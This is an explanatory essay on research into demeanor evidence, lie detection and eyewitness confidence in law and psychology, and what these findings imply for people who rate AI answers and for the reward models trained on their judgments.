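# Demeanor evidence research and what it implies for people who rate AI answers

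## What is demeanor evidence, and what do raters of AI answers do?

Demeanor evidence is a witness's appearance, voice and behavior on the stand, which judges and jurors use to help decide whether to believe the testimony. Examples include fidgeting, a steady gaze, a shaky voice and a long pause before an answer. Courts in the English and American tradition have relied on it for hundreds of years, and psychologists have spent decades testing whether it works. Their results also bear on the newer job of rating AI answers. Raters score answers or choose the better of two, and developers use those judgments to compare and train models. Raters also have to decide what to believe, often quickly, and a wrong answer can sound confident and be well written.

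### Where the law relies on demeanor

*Demeanor* (Wellborn, 1991), a law review article that questions the practice of judging witnesses by their demeanor, sorts the cues into face, body and voice. *Demeanor Credibility* (Timony, 2000), which defends the practice, adds dress and general appearance. Timony, then the chief administrative law judge of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, retells a story about the defense lawyer Clarence Darrow, who faced a prosecution witness with bleary eyes, matted hair and filthy clothes. In cross-examination, Darrow only asked the man to stand up and turn around for the jury.

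Normally a party has to offer a piece of evidence and the judge has to admit it, but a witness's demeanor counts as evidence without either step. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the classic American treatise on evidence, held that it is "always assumed to be in evidence" and that no definite rules fix what it means. Jurors rarely have to explain how they interpreted it. Judges who explain their own interpretations can be reversed. Timony recounts that in 1933 the Supreme Court found reversible error where a trial judge had told jurors that a witness who wipes his hands while testifying is almost always lying.

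Several legal rules rely on this unspoken evidence to varying degrees, most plainly the preference for live testimony. Rule 43(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in U.S. federal courts, requires witnesses to testify in open court and permits a remote link only for good cause, in compelling circumstances and with safeguards. The committee behind the 1996 version of the rule wrote that the chance to judge a witness's demeanor face-to-face is "accorded great value in our tradition". Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers, quoted that passage in *The “Compelling Circumstances” Requirement for Remote Testimony Should Not Be Removed* (2026) because the committee is now considering loosening the rule. Vance (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*, set out a working draft that would drop the "compelling circumstances"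 test. The drafters still describe face-to-face evaluation as the time-honored way to judge credibility, and their note does not cite the experiments on the subject. They do mention reports that some jurors prefer live video, partly because not every seat in a courtroom has a good view of the witness. When the U.S. Courts opened rule changes for public comment in August 2026, Rule 43 was not among them.

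The U.S. Constitution gives the accused in a criminal case a right to confront the witnesses against him. The standard quotation on the purpose of this right comes from the Supreme Court's *Mattox v. United States*, an 1895 murder case. The Court explained that the right lets the accused cross-examine the witness and lets jurors look at the witness and "judge by his demeanor upon the stand". Lawyers less often quote the outcome, which was that the Court allowed testimony from two witnesses the jury couldn't see. Both had testified for the government at Mattox's first trial and died before his second, where the prosecution read the jury a stenographer's record of their testimony. It was the strongest proof against him. The Court allowed it because Mattox had already cross-examined both witnesses, and the justices thought it would go too far to free a convicted man because a witness had died.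 They called what he had lost "an incidental benefit".

Coy v. Iowa (1988), a later case that Wellborn discusses, separates demeanor from confrontation in the other direction. A screen stood between the defendant and two thirteen-year-old girls who were testifying against him. The jurors had a full view of the girls' demeanor, but the Supreme Court still reversed the convictions, reasoning that people find it harder to lie about someone to his face. This claim is about how the defendant's presence affects witnesses, and it could be true even if jurors learned nothing from watching them.

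Demeanor is also one reason given for the rule against hearsay, which keeps out most statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove what they assert. The drafters' introductory note, reprinted in the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), lists perception, memory and narration as the factors in evaluating testimony. A witness in court is under oath, in view and open to questioning, unlike an absent speaker. Wellborn thinks the rule is needed mostly because the absent speaker can't be cross-examined, and that demeanor matters little here, which seems right.

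Appeal courts rely on demeanor more openly. Under Rule 52(a), an appeal court must leave a trial judge's findings of fact alone unless they are clearly erroneous. It must also "give due regard to the trial court's opportunity to judge the witnesses' credibility" (quoted by the Fifth Circuit, 2016). The leading case is Anderson v. Bessemer City (1985), in which the U.S. Supreme Court reversed an appeal court for overturning a trial judge's finding of sex discrimination. In an older case, *Georgia Casualty & Surety Company v. Dorothy Marie Knott* (1965), the appeal judges admitted to some doubt about one of the findings, but deferred to a trial judge who had seen the witnesses' "directness or hesitation, their certainty or doubt". The judges thus treated how sure a witness sounds as useful evidence that a reader of the record misses.

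Wellborn argues that deference to trial courts' findings can be justified without relying on demeanor. Since 1985, Rule 52(a) has expressly covered findings based only on documents, where there is no demeanor to observe. That deference is justified because retrying facts on appeal is slow, costly and bad for confidence in trial courts. Wellborn objects only when an appeal court upholds a finding that looks clearly wrong on the record by supposing that the witness's manner might explain it.

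Courts have never fully trusted demeanor. According to Wellborn, no court lets a jury find that something happened merely because it disbelieved a witness who denied it. Most also don't let a jury reject the testimony of a disinterested witness whom nobody has contradicted or impeached. Utah's supreme court wanted more than "the batting of an eye" to support a finding of fact. Timony, though sympathetic to demeanor evidence, lists it as one of several kinds of credibility evidence, along with bias, character, earlier inconsistent statements and the plausibility of the story. Jurors can check most of the others against something besides the witness's manner.

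### Sincerity and accuracy

Wellborn's article distinguishes two ways testimony can be false. The witness may lack sincerity, which is the willingness to tell the truth, or accuracy, which here means that the witness's beliefs are correct. Accuracy depends on how well the witness saw the event and remembers it. A shop clerk who picks the wrong man out of a lineup, and would swear to it, is sincere but inaccurate.

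Courts and lawyers have written a great deal about demeanor as a sign of sincerity and very little about demeanor as a sign of accuracy. This is understandable, because there is at least an explanation of how lying might show. The liar knows the truth and fears exposure, and the strain shows in the face or hands. Experiments give this explanation little support, since most people do hardly better than chance at spotting lies. Honest mistakes have no similar explanation, because a mistaken witness doesn't know about the error and so has nothing to hide. About the only thing in that witness's manner that could help is confidence, and it would help only if sure witnesses were right more often than unsure ones.

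Raters of AI answers usually need to judge accuracy. Whether a language model can lie, and how one would tell, is disputed, but a rater checking a date or a dosage can mostly ignore that dispute. A wrong AI answer is therefore more like a mistaken eyewitness's testimony than a perjurer's.

### What a rater does

Suppose a rater is given the prompt "When did Swiss women get the vote in federal elections?" and two answers. Answer A is 200 words long, with a heading and three bullet points, and states without hedging that they won it in the 1959 referendum. Answer B is two sentences long. It gives the year as 1971, "as far as I know", and adds that voters had rejected the change in 1959. The rater has four minutes to pick the better answer and rate the quality of each from 1 to 7.

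Answer B is right. A rater who knows some Swiss history sees this at once, and another can find out with a quick search. A third may go by how the answers read, since A looks thorough and B sounds like a guess. All three submit the same form, which doesn't show how they decided.

The example mixes two common formats. In single scoring, the rater gives each answer its own number. This is simple, but raters use scales differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 6. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the rater only says which answer is better. However, it doesn't show how good either answer is, and one would still have won even if both had given 1959.

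A rubric is a list of criteria written in advance. For this prompt, it might give four points for the year 1971, one for mentioning the failed vote of 1959, and one for staying under 100 words. Answer B then gets all six points and Answer A gets none. The rubric draws the rater's attention to the claim, but only because its writer already knew the right year. For many prompts, nobody has worked out the right answer beforehand.

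### Where the ratings go

Some ratings feed leaderboards, which rank models against each other. On one familiar kind of leaderboard, visitors type in their own prompts, see answers from two unnamed models and vote. The site then has to turn a heap of votes into a ranking, and a standard tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength $s$ and assumes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

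If the strengths are equal, A has an even chance of winning a vote, and if A leads by one unit, it should win about 73% of the votes. The site's software picks the strengths that best fit the votes it has, then ranks by strength.

Other ratings go into training. Raters can't score the enormous number of answers that a model produces while it learns, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would have chosen. It usually relies on the same formula, except that the strengths now belong to single answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ the reward model computes a score $r(x, y)$, and its training adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred, $y_w$, tend to score above the ones they passed over, $y_l$. In symbols, training makes this quantity small on average over all the comparisons:

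$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}$$

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then uses the reward model as a stand-in for the raters. The AI model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so that the whole procedure looks for a model $\pi$ that maximizes

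$$\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where KL measures how different the trained model's answers have become from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how much that difference costs.

None of these formulas has a term for correctness, which enters them only through the raters' choices. If the third rater above picks Answer A, the training data record that A beat B but not why, so the reward model is trained the same way whether the rater chose A for the year 1959 or for the bullet points. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers with a program instead of a rater, but no such program exists for most questions people ask about medicine, history or their own affairs.

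### Style cues, and why they are not always noise

A rater reading an AI's text answer, like someone reading a transcript, sees no face and hears no voice. Wellborn thought that transcripts were probably a better basis for judging credibility than live testimony, because they remove the misleading cues and leave the words. But text has style cues of its own. A style cue in a text answer is any feature of how the answer presents its claims, as distinct from what it claims: length, headings, bullet points and bold type, politeness, smooth sentences, and assertiveness, which is how sure the text sounds. Answers A and B would differ in most of these even if both had given the same year.

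Raters should consider some aspects of presentation, because clarity is part of what they judge. Numbered steps for resetting a router are easier to follow than the same steps buried in a paragraph, and a muddled explanation is worse than a clear one even when every sentence in it is true.

Style also sometimes changes the claim itself. Timony's example is a scene from the film *My Cousin Vinny*. A sheriff tells a young man that he is under arrest for shooting a store clerk, and the young man repeats "I shot the store clerk" in disbelief. On paper, his words read as a confession. In written answers, a hedge can change the claim. "As far as I know, it was 1971" is a weaker claim than "It was 1971", and if a model hedges mostly when it is likely to be wrong, a rater who disregards the hedge loses useful information.

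A rater who prefers the numbered steps because they are easier to follow is judging quality. The problem arises when a rater infers from the tidy steps that the writer must know about routers, and never checks whether step three is true. Psychologists use "cue validity" for how strongly a cue correlates with the thing being judged, in this case correctness, and "cue utilization" for how strongly it correlates with people's judgments. A neat layout could have low validity and high utilization, in which case a rater's scores would follow the layout while appearing to measure correctness. Wellborn's question about jurors also applies to raters, namely when they rely on style instead of checking the content.

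## How well do people judge honesty from a speaker's manner, and why do they fail?

In a typical lie-detection experiment, some people make a short statement that is either true or a deliberate lie, and others watch a recording and judge which it was. Half the statements are usually lies, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled every such study in English that they could find. The 206 documents, the oldest from 1941, covered 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. The judges were right 54% of the time, correctly identifying 61% of the truthful statements and 47% of the lies.

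The judges did not know the speakers and had no lie detector, no coaching from the experimenters and no time to look anything up. A typical study gave 41 judges one statement from each of 16 speakers, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds. Accuracy varied surprisingly little between studies. One group of judges averaged 73% and another 31%, but the variation was mostly among small studies, where chance has more effect. In the largest study, with more than 10,000 judgments, accuracy was 54.3%.

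Judges score four points above chance, which reflects a real ability but isn't enough to settle whether a particular witness is lying. Because judges differ little from each other in accuracy, that gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, larger than roughly 60% of the effects that social psychologists study.

Experience doesn't seem to help. The pool included 2,842 people whose jobs should give them practice at judging honesty, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. In 19 studies, experts and laypeople judged the same statements, and the experts did no better. Across the whole literature, experts were a little more suspicious, believing about 52% of statements compared with about 56% for other judges. Suspicion alone doesn't improve accuracy much, because groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more true statements.

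### Watching, listening and reading

Most of these judges both saw and heard the speaker. The law's more specific claim is that people who watch a witness judge better than people who have only the words. Several experiments have compared these two groups directly, and Wellborn based much of his argument on them.

In 1968 Maier and Thurber had about 150 people judge four versions of an interview in which a professor asks a student whether he altered an exam before handing it back for regrading. The student is lying in two of them. One group watched, another listened to a tape, and another read a transcript. Listeners and readers were right about 77% of the time and watchers only 58%. But the students were playing a role, and with only four performances, the watchers may have been reacting to how those particular people acted.

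Hocking and colleagues (1979) avoided the role-playing. Their speakers were criminal justice students who believed that lying well was a useful police skill and that their results would go to their school. The researchers showed the interviews to 719 observers in 14 forms. When the speakers answered factual questions, observers who saw only the picture scored .467, which is below chance. Those who read a transcript scored .625, and those who heard the audio scored .613. Observers who saw color video of the head and body with sound scored .637, not significantly better than those who read the transcript.

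Two other experiments from 1978 had similar but less dramatic results. Littlepage and Pineault used clips from *To Tell the Truth*, a television game show in which two impostors and an honest contestant all claim to be the same person. People who only heard the clips did as well as people who also saw the faces, and people who saw silent faces did no better than chance. Dubbing in a different speaker's voice made no significant difference, so viewers apparently learned little from tone of voice. In Miller and Fontes's experiment, nobody did significantly better than chance. People scored nearly the same whether they watched live, watched a video or read a transcript, and they scored worse with audio alone.

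Bond and DePaulo's larger comparison included 50 studies that varied the medium. In these, judges who watched silent video did worse than judges who had audio, audio with video, or a transcript, and the last three groups didn't differ significantly from each other. Across the whole literature, accuracy was 50.5% for video alone, 53.0% for audio alone and 54.0% for the two together. So the words carry nearly all of the usable information. The evidence that adding the picture reduces accuracy, as it did in Maier and Thurber's experiment, is much weaker.

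Watching a speaker's body instead of their face doesn't seem to help people detect lies. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed in 1969 that liars control their faces well and their bodies badly. A 1979 experiment by Littlepage and Pineault seemed to support this: judges got 76% right from shots of the body with sound and 53% from shots of the face with sound. But when Bond and DePaulo pooled the silent-video studies, judges who saw only the body did no better than those who saw only the face, and neither group did better than chance. Only nine groups had seen the body alone, so the question isn't fully settled.

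Judges in the United States, Britain and Canada have ruled that witnesses may not testify in a niqab, a veil that covers much of the face, partly because they thought people must see a face to detect a lie. Leach, Ammar and colleagues tested this in *Less is more?* (2016). They randomly assigned women to lie or tell the truth while wearing a niqab, a hijab (which covers the head) or no veil. In the first study, 232 Canadians detected lies better when the women wore either kind of veil than when they wore none. A second study, with 291 people in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands, partly replicated the result, and participants again did better with both veils than with none.

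This is good evidence against the judges' assumption. It is weaker evidence that hiding the face makes people better at detecting lies, because observers also did better when witnesses wore a hijab, which leaves the face visible. Perhaps veils of any kind made observers listen more carefully. Leach and colleagues did find that covering part of the face changed how observers decided, without making them more hostile to the witness.

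### What a verdict of "lying" is worth

The 54% figure depends on a feature of the experiments that is rare outside them, which is that half the speakers are lying. Suppose that judges keep the same rates, recognizing 61% of truths and 47% of lies, while the share of honest speakers, $p$, changes. Their overall accuracy is then

$$0.61\,p + 0.47\,(1 - p)$$

With $p = 0.5$ this gives 54%. If 90% of the speakers are honest, it gives about 60%, which sounds like an improvement.

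Suppose the judges hear 1,000 statements, 900 of them true. They accept 549 of the true statements and wrongly reject 351. Of the 100 lies, they catch 47 and accept 53. Only 47 of the 398 statements they call lies, about 12%, are actually lies, compared with 10% of all the statements. Of the statements they believe, 91% are true, compared with 90% of all the statements. A judge who believed everybody would be right 90% of the time but would catch no liars.

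People correctly identify a liar 47% of the time and mistake an honest person for a liar 39% of the time. The ratio of those rates is about 1.2, so a verdict of "lying" multiplies the prior odds that the speaker lied by about 1.2. If the prior odds were even, the probability that the speaker lied rises from 50% to about 55%. If they were one to nine, it rises from 10% to about 12%.

In practice the two rates probably don't stay fixed. Bond and DePaulo point out that people have hunches about where lying is common and adjust to them, while liars who can choose their targets will choose trusting ones. Laboratory studies may understate how trusting people are, because the experimenter makes the judges consider whether each speaker is lying, which people seldom do in ordinary conversation.

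Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people start by assuming others are honest when they communicate. Levine measures truth bias as the share of all messages that people judge honest, and reports that it always exceeds one half in his research. As a result, people judge truths more accurately than lies, which he calls the veracity effect, so their overall accuracy depends on the mix of the two. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data from the standpoint of this theory and examines how the field's usual 50–50 split between truths and lies affects its results. Under the theory, truth bias seems fairly sensible because believing people by default works well where most of them are honest, though it works badly for anyone whose job is to find those who aren't.

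Researchers disagree about what causes the truth bias. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) emphasize the social consequences of calling someone a liar, especially if the accusation is wrong. Bond and DePaulo think people stereotype liars as ashamed and tormented, though most liars aren't, because people easily excuse their own lies. The experiments in *The Source of the Truth Bias* favor a different account, in which people believe a statement when it seems consistent with itself. The time judges had to think didn't explain why their bias declined. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney's account is probably the least relevant to people who rate AI answers, since rejecting an answer doesn't mean calling anyone a liar. Raters could still believe a false answer because it is consistent with itself.

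### Weak cues or wrong beliefs?

Judges may score poorly because they look for the wrong things, such as shifty eyes, or because liars behave so much like honest people that even a judge who looked for the right things would do badly. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tried to separate these two explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for judgments that rest on uncertain cues.

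The model puts the speaker on one side, the judge on the other and the cues in between. Each cue has a validity and a utilization, with lying now as the thing being judged. The amount of detail in a story has a validity of −.20, because liars give somewhat less of it, and a utilization of −.37, because judges distrust vague stories. To handle many cues at once, the model breaks accuracy into three parts:

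$$\text{accuracy} = R_{\text{dec}} \times R_{\text{per}} \times G$$

Accuracy here is the correlation between judged lying and actual lying. $R_{\text{dec}}$ measures how well a set of cues predicts who is lying. To calculate it, a researcher uses regression to combine the measured cues into the best available prediction, then correlates that prediction with who actually lied. $R_{\text{per}}$ is calculated the same way, but measures how well the cues predict whom judges will disbelieve. It falls if judges are inconsistent or respond to things that nobody measured. $G$ is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It equals 1 if judges combine the cues as the best prediction does and −1 if they combine them in exactly the opposite way.

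In their fourth meta-analysis, Hartwig and Bond estimated $R_{\text{dec}}$ at .36 from 59 groups of speakers and $R_{\text{per}}$ at .63 from 30 groups. With accuracy at .21, from Bond and DePaulo, the equation becomes

$$.21 = .36 \times .63 \times .93$$

The smallest number on the right is the one for the cues. Judges who used the measured cues with perfect consistency and perfect weights would still reach an accuracy of only .36. If the cues perfectly distinguished lies from truth and judges stayed as they are, accuracy would rise to about .59. An earlier review of 249 studies of other kinds of judgment found averages of about .80 for how well cues predict the truth, how well they predict the judgments, and how well the two predictions match. In lie detection, the two predictions match more closely than that, but the cues predict the truth much less well.

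The .93 needs some care, because Hartwig and Bond didn't measure it. They divided .21 by the product of the other two numbers, so the equation balances by construction. The shortcut also assumes that whatever the cues miss about lying is unrelated to whatever they miss about the judgments. Without that assumption the formula has another term:

$$\text{accuracy} = R_{\text{dec}} R_{\text{per}} G + C\sqrt{1 - R_{\text{dec}}^2}\sqrt{1 - R_{\text{per}}^2}$$

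$C$ would be above zero if, for example, judges noticed something useful in the voice that the researchers hadn't coded. Hartwig and Bond knew of no study that had reported $C$ for lie detection. If $C$ is between .02 and .06, as is typical in other fields, $G$ drops to between .86 and .73. The .21 was converted from the 0.4 standard deviations above, whereas single verdicts that are right 54% of the time on an even mix of truths and lies would correlate only about .08 with the truth.

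The argument doesn't rest on $G$ alone. Hartwig and Bond also compared 57 cues and found that the ones that go with lying are largely the ones that make judges suspicious. Across cues, the strength of a cue's link to lying (its validity) correlated at .59 with the strength of its link to judges' suspicion (its utilization). In 25 groups of speakers for which researchers had measured both in the same study, the correlation was .72, though it varied widely between groups. Judges mostly err by relying too heavily on cues that point weakly in the right direction. The average utilization was .25 and the average validity .09. The difference was statistically significant for 22 of the 57 cues, and utilization was stronger than validity for all 22.

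| Cue | Correlation with seeming to lie | Correlation with lying | Speakers behind the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −.59 | −.02 | 90 |
| Story is plausible | −.47 | −.11 | 395 |
| Sounds uncertain | .43 | .14 | 329 |
| Gives details | −.37 | −.20 | 883 |
| Averts gaze | .28 | .05 | 411 |
| Makes eye contact | −.15 | .00 | 1,491 |

Competence is the largest exception in the table. People tend to believe speakers who seem competent, but seeming competent appears unrelated to telling the truth. The validity figure comes from three small samples, though, and 90 speakers are too few to easily rule out a true correlation of around −.2. Competence is also an impression rather than a countable behavior, and some judges may have formed it after deciding that the speaker was lying. It is still the cue most worth remembering when rating AI answers, which can seem very competent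 whether they are right or wrong.

When researchers asked people in 58 countries how to spot a liar, avoiding eye contact was the most common answer in 51 of them. Yet eye contact only weakly predicts people's judgments of honesty, and 30 other cues predict them better than gaze aversion does. People apparently don't know which cues they rely on. Anyone who wants to know what judges or raters rely on should look at their decisions before asking for their reasons.

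If people misjudge honesty mainly because the cues are weak, teaching them better cues won't help much. Most training of this kind has produced small gains or none.

### How solid are the cues themselves?

Most of the validity figures above come from DePaulo and colleagues (2003), whose *Cues to Deception* covered 120 studies and 158 possible cues. They found that most behaviors had little or no connection with lying, and that fidgeting, blushing and averted eyes didn't reliably distinguish liars. Liars tended to have higher voices and more dilated pupils, and they told shorter, less detailed and slightly less plausible stories. Markey and colleagues (2022), who study calls to emergency services about homicides, put the median correlation between a single cue and everyday lying at .05, and the highest at .31.

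Even these modest numbers may be too large. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to show how small samples, few studies per cue and a preference for publishing positive results could make weak or nonexistent cues look useful. A small study can only reach statistical significance if the effect it observes is large, so if journals favor significant results, the published average will be too high, sometimes by a lot. Luke concluded that for many cues, researchers can't tell from the literature whether an effect is real or a false positive.

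In Hartwig and Bond's list, appearing to think hard has one of the highest correlations with lying, .29, but that figure comes from only eight speakers. The four cues measured in the most speakers, more than 1,300 for each cue, are length of response, eye contact, delay before answering and smiling. Their correlations with lying range from −.04 to .00.

Luke's criticism mostly strengthens the case that the cues are weak, but it also makes the lens equation harder to balance. If the true value of $R_{\text{dec}}$ were below about .33, an accuracy of .21 would require $G$ to be greater than 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Nobody has settled whether judges pick up something that researchers haven't measured or the .21 is too high.

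In *Cry Me a River* (2012), Ten Brinke and Porter analyzed recordings of 78 televised pleas for the return of a missing relative, some made by people who had murdered the relative. They looked at speech, body language and facial expressions. A raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative phrases such as "I guess" together distinguished the liars from the sincere with 90% accuracy. That is far higher than anything in Bond and DePaulo's pool, but it came from careful coding of recordings, not from people watching in real time.

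Ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues (2025) then tested the formula on new cases in *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception*. The study was a registered report, meaning that the researchers fixed their methods and reviewers assessed them before the results were known. Only some of the cues showed up again, and all the cues combined did no better than chance, according to UBC's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*. A formula fitted to one set of cases will usually lose some accuracy on the next, because it partly fits chance features of the first set. This one lost its entire advantage over chance, which suggests that police should never have used the 90% figure to guide an interview.

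### The case for demeanor

Defenders of demeanor evidence can fairly say that a student lying for an experimenter has little to lose. Markey and colleagues argue that cues should be stronger when people lie about something as serious as a killing, because the emotions are hard to fake. An emergency call also comes soon after the event, which presumably leaves the caller little time to prepare, and Bond and DePaulo found that judges do slightly better with unprepared lies. Ten Brinke similarly argues that liars who badly want to be believed may try so hard that they show more signs of lying.

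Bond and DePaulo's evidence on motivation is mixed. In 20 studies that varied how much speakers had at stake, lies by motivated speakers were somewhat easier to detect. But when they compared all the studies with motivated speakers to all those without, accuracy was practically the same, 53.9% against 53.4%. Motivated speakers also looked less honest whether or not they were lying. In silent video, judges believed 54% of unmotivated speakers and 47% of motivated ones.

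An innocent defendant has every reason to want the jury's belief, and wanting it can make them look dishonest. Wellborn describes the same danger in cross-examination, where hostile questioning makes honest people nervous and observers read the nerves as lying. Ekman called this the Othello error, after the husband who takes his wife's distress at a false accusation as proof of her guilt. Very high stakes might still produce usable cues, and laboratories can't rule this out because they can't ethically threaten volunteers with prison. The most promising evidence for such cues came from pleas for missing relatives, but that evidence now looks weaker.

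Another objection to the experiments is that if people hesitate to call anyone a liar, an explicit verdict may hide what they noticed. Hartwig and Bond cite some support for this. In one meta-analysis, judges felt more confident after hearing truthful statements than after hearing lies, whatever verdict they gave. In a study of close relationships, people felt more suspicious of lies without judging them more accurately. Intuition may therefore hold a little more information than the verdicts show, but not much if the cues are as weak as they seem, and jurors still have to give a verdict.

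Trials also last longer than 52 seconds, so jurors may watch a witness for hours and learn how the person normally behaves. In the experiments that tested this, judges who had seen a speaker before were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for judges who hadn't. This is probably the best evidence that watching can help, but the gain is fewer than four correct judgments in a hundred. Familiarity also made judges more willing to believe the speaker.

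Minzner (2008), in *Detecting Lies Using Demeanor, Bias, and Context*, argues that a witness's biases and the context of the testimony play a large part in whether people catch a lie. A juror may know, for example, that the witness is the defendant's brother, or that the prosecutor has offered the witness a lighter sentence. Experimenters remove this kind of information to isolate behavior, and Bond and DePaulo's main reservation about the research is that it leaves this information out. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they usually mention physical evidence or someone else's account, and rarely how the liar behaved. The discovery often took days or months.

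This is a good reason to think juries do better than 54%, but it is a poor defense of relying on demeanor. Almost everything Minzner adds would also be in the transcript, including the brother's family relationship.

Wellborn doubts that context, cross-examination, deliberation or the preparation of witnesses could make demeanor more informative at a trial. Much of his argument is plausible reasoning with few experiments behind it, but he does cite one from 1924, in which William Marston recreated most of a trial. Two juries heard twelve witnesses in person and two read the testimony, and the readers' findings were more accurate and more complete. The juries in the courtroom had believed a dishonest witness who told an absurd story with great self-confidence. An experiment with four juries and a single case proves little, but it doesn't support the idea that trial conditions make demeanor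 more informative.

A better defense of cross-examination is that good questions can create cues where there were none. In an experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, some volunteers stole a wallet from a briefcase and others only touched the briefcase for an innocent reason. The interviewers knew that both groups had left fingerprints on it. When they mentioned the fingerprints at the start, thieves and innocent volunteers both gave plausible explanations, and observers couldn't tell them apart. When the interviewers withheld this evidence and asked whether the person had seen or touched a briefcase, many of the thieves said they hadn't been near it. That lie contradicted a known fact, so someone reading a transcript could have caught it as easily as someone watching the interview.

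## Does a speaker's confidence show that the speaker is right?

Good questions can expose a lie, but they are less likely to expose an honest mistake, so jurors have little to go on except how sure the witness sounds. Many people in the justice system believe that confident eyewitnesses are more often right. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite surveys in which 56% of jurors, 73% of police officers and 75% of prosecutors held this belief, compared with 40% of defense attorneys. In *Neil v. Biggers* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court treated an eyewitness's confidence as an important sign of accuracy.

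### Mock trials with real mistakes

Researchers who stage a crime know who did it, so they can check whether jurors believe the right witnesses. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Juror Perceptions in Eyewitness Identification* (Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson, 1979) describes an experiment in which the theft of a calculator was staged 127 times, each time in front of one student, who was then asked to pick the thief from six photographs. The researchers cross-examined 24 witnesses who had picked the thief and 18 who had picked someone innocent. Another 201 students, acting as jurors, judged whether the witnesses had identified the right person.

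The jurors believed the witnesses about 80% of the time and couldn't tell the two groups apart. The researchers measured this with a statistic called $d'$:

$$d' = z(\text{share of accurate witnesses believed}) - z(\text{share of mistaken witnesses believed})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, and a $d'$ of zero means that jurors believe accurate and mistaken witnesses equally often. Wells and colleagues found a $d'$ of .02 overall. It was .35 with leading questions and −.39 with neutral ones, so jurors believed mistaken witnesses more often than accurate ones under neutral questioning. At an overall belief rate of 80%, a $d'$ of .35 means believing roughly 85% of accurate witnesses and 75% of mistaken ones. Only 42 witnesses were split between the two styles of questioning, so the reversal may partly reflect which witnesses happened to be in each group.

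How confident a witness seemed to jurors accounted for 50% of the variance in their decisions to believe the witness, but it was unrelated to whether the witness was right. In lens model terms, perceived confidence had high utilization and almost no validity.

Believing 80% of witnesses was close to right for this crime, since 74% of the witnesses who picked anyone had picked the thief. Wells and colleagues worried that jurors might believe about 80% of witnesses even for crimes that are much harder to see.

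Lawyers objected that the questioners in these experiments were psychology students with a script, who didn't follow up on obviously inadequate answers. Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor (1989), in *Mock-Juror Belief of Accurate and Inaccurate Eyewitnesses*, therefore held trials in an old courthouse in Kingston, Ontario. Half the questioners were lawyers who had passed the bar an average of 12 years earlier, and half were senior law students. They could ask whatever they liked, and cross-examinations lasted from about 3 minutes to more than 35. The researchers filmed eight witnesses who had identified the thief and eight who had identified an innocent man, then showed the films to 178 students.

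Of these mock jurors, 68% voted guilty after seeing an accurate witness and 70% after seeing a mistaken one. Experienced lawyers did no better than law students on either side, although jurors could tell the two groups apart and thought the experienced lawyers had done a better job. One defense lawyer was so sure he had discredited the witness that he skipped his closing statement, and the prosecutor agreed that a judge would dismiss the case. Still, 73% of the jurors who saw that film voted guilty.

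The correlation between how confident a witness seemed and a guilty vote was .29, lower than the roughly .5 found in earlier studies, perhaps because the lawyers didn't consistently ask witnesses how certain they were. Jurors gave their verdict and rated the witness's confidence on the same questionnaire, so some may have rated a witness as confident because they already believed the testimony.

Wellborn thinks these results count even more heavily against demeanor evidence than the lie-detection experiments do, because the jurors had both the witness's words and manner and still did no better than chance. Identifying a stranger is a hard test of perception and memory, so Wellborn would expect manner to reveal a faulty memory here if it ever did.

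That argument is reasonable, but witnesses to a staged theft all see much the same event, so a juror has few differences to notice. In *Witnessing-condition Heterogeneity and Witnesses’ Versus Investigators’ Confidence*, Lindsay, Nilsen and Read gave some witnesses a much better view than others. Across 144 pairs of a witness and a questioner, the questioners could tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, though the witnesses' confidence was a better guide than the questioners' judgment.

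### Confidence at the lineup and confidence in court

Wells later thought courts had become too suspicious of confidence. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, object to jury instructions such as New Jersey's, which call confidence "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". They argue that such instructions don't distinguish a witness's confidence at the first identification from their confidence at trial.

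According to Wixted and Wells, an adult witness's confidence at the lineup is highly informative about whether the identification is correct, if the police run the lineup properly. The lineup should contain one suspect, who doesn't stand out, and at least five people known to be innocent. The officer in charge shouldn't know which person is the suspect, should warn the witness that the culprit may not be there, and should immediately record how sure the witness is. In staged crimes and police field studies that met these conditions, witnesses who confidently identified the suspect were usually right.

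An unfair lineup can make a witness's high confidence an unreliable sign of accuracy. If only the suspect fits the witness's description, for example, the witness may confidently identify an innocent suspect. Low confidence at the first identification is a warning that the witness may be wrong, however the police ran the lineup.

Confidence can be useful evidence of accuracy even when the two are only weakly correlated. If 72 of 80 sure witnesses and 12 of 20 unsure ones are right, the correlation between being sure and being right is only about .33. Yet 90% of the sure witnesses are right, compared with 60% of the unsure ones, a difference that would matter to a jury. If the unsure witnesses have become sure by the time of the trial, the jury can no longer tell the two groups apart.

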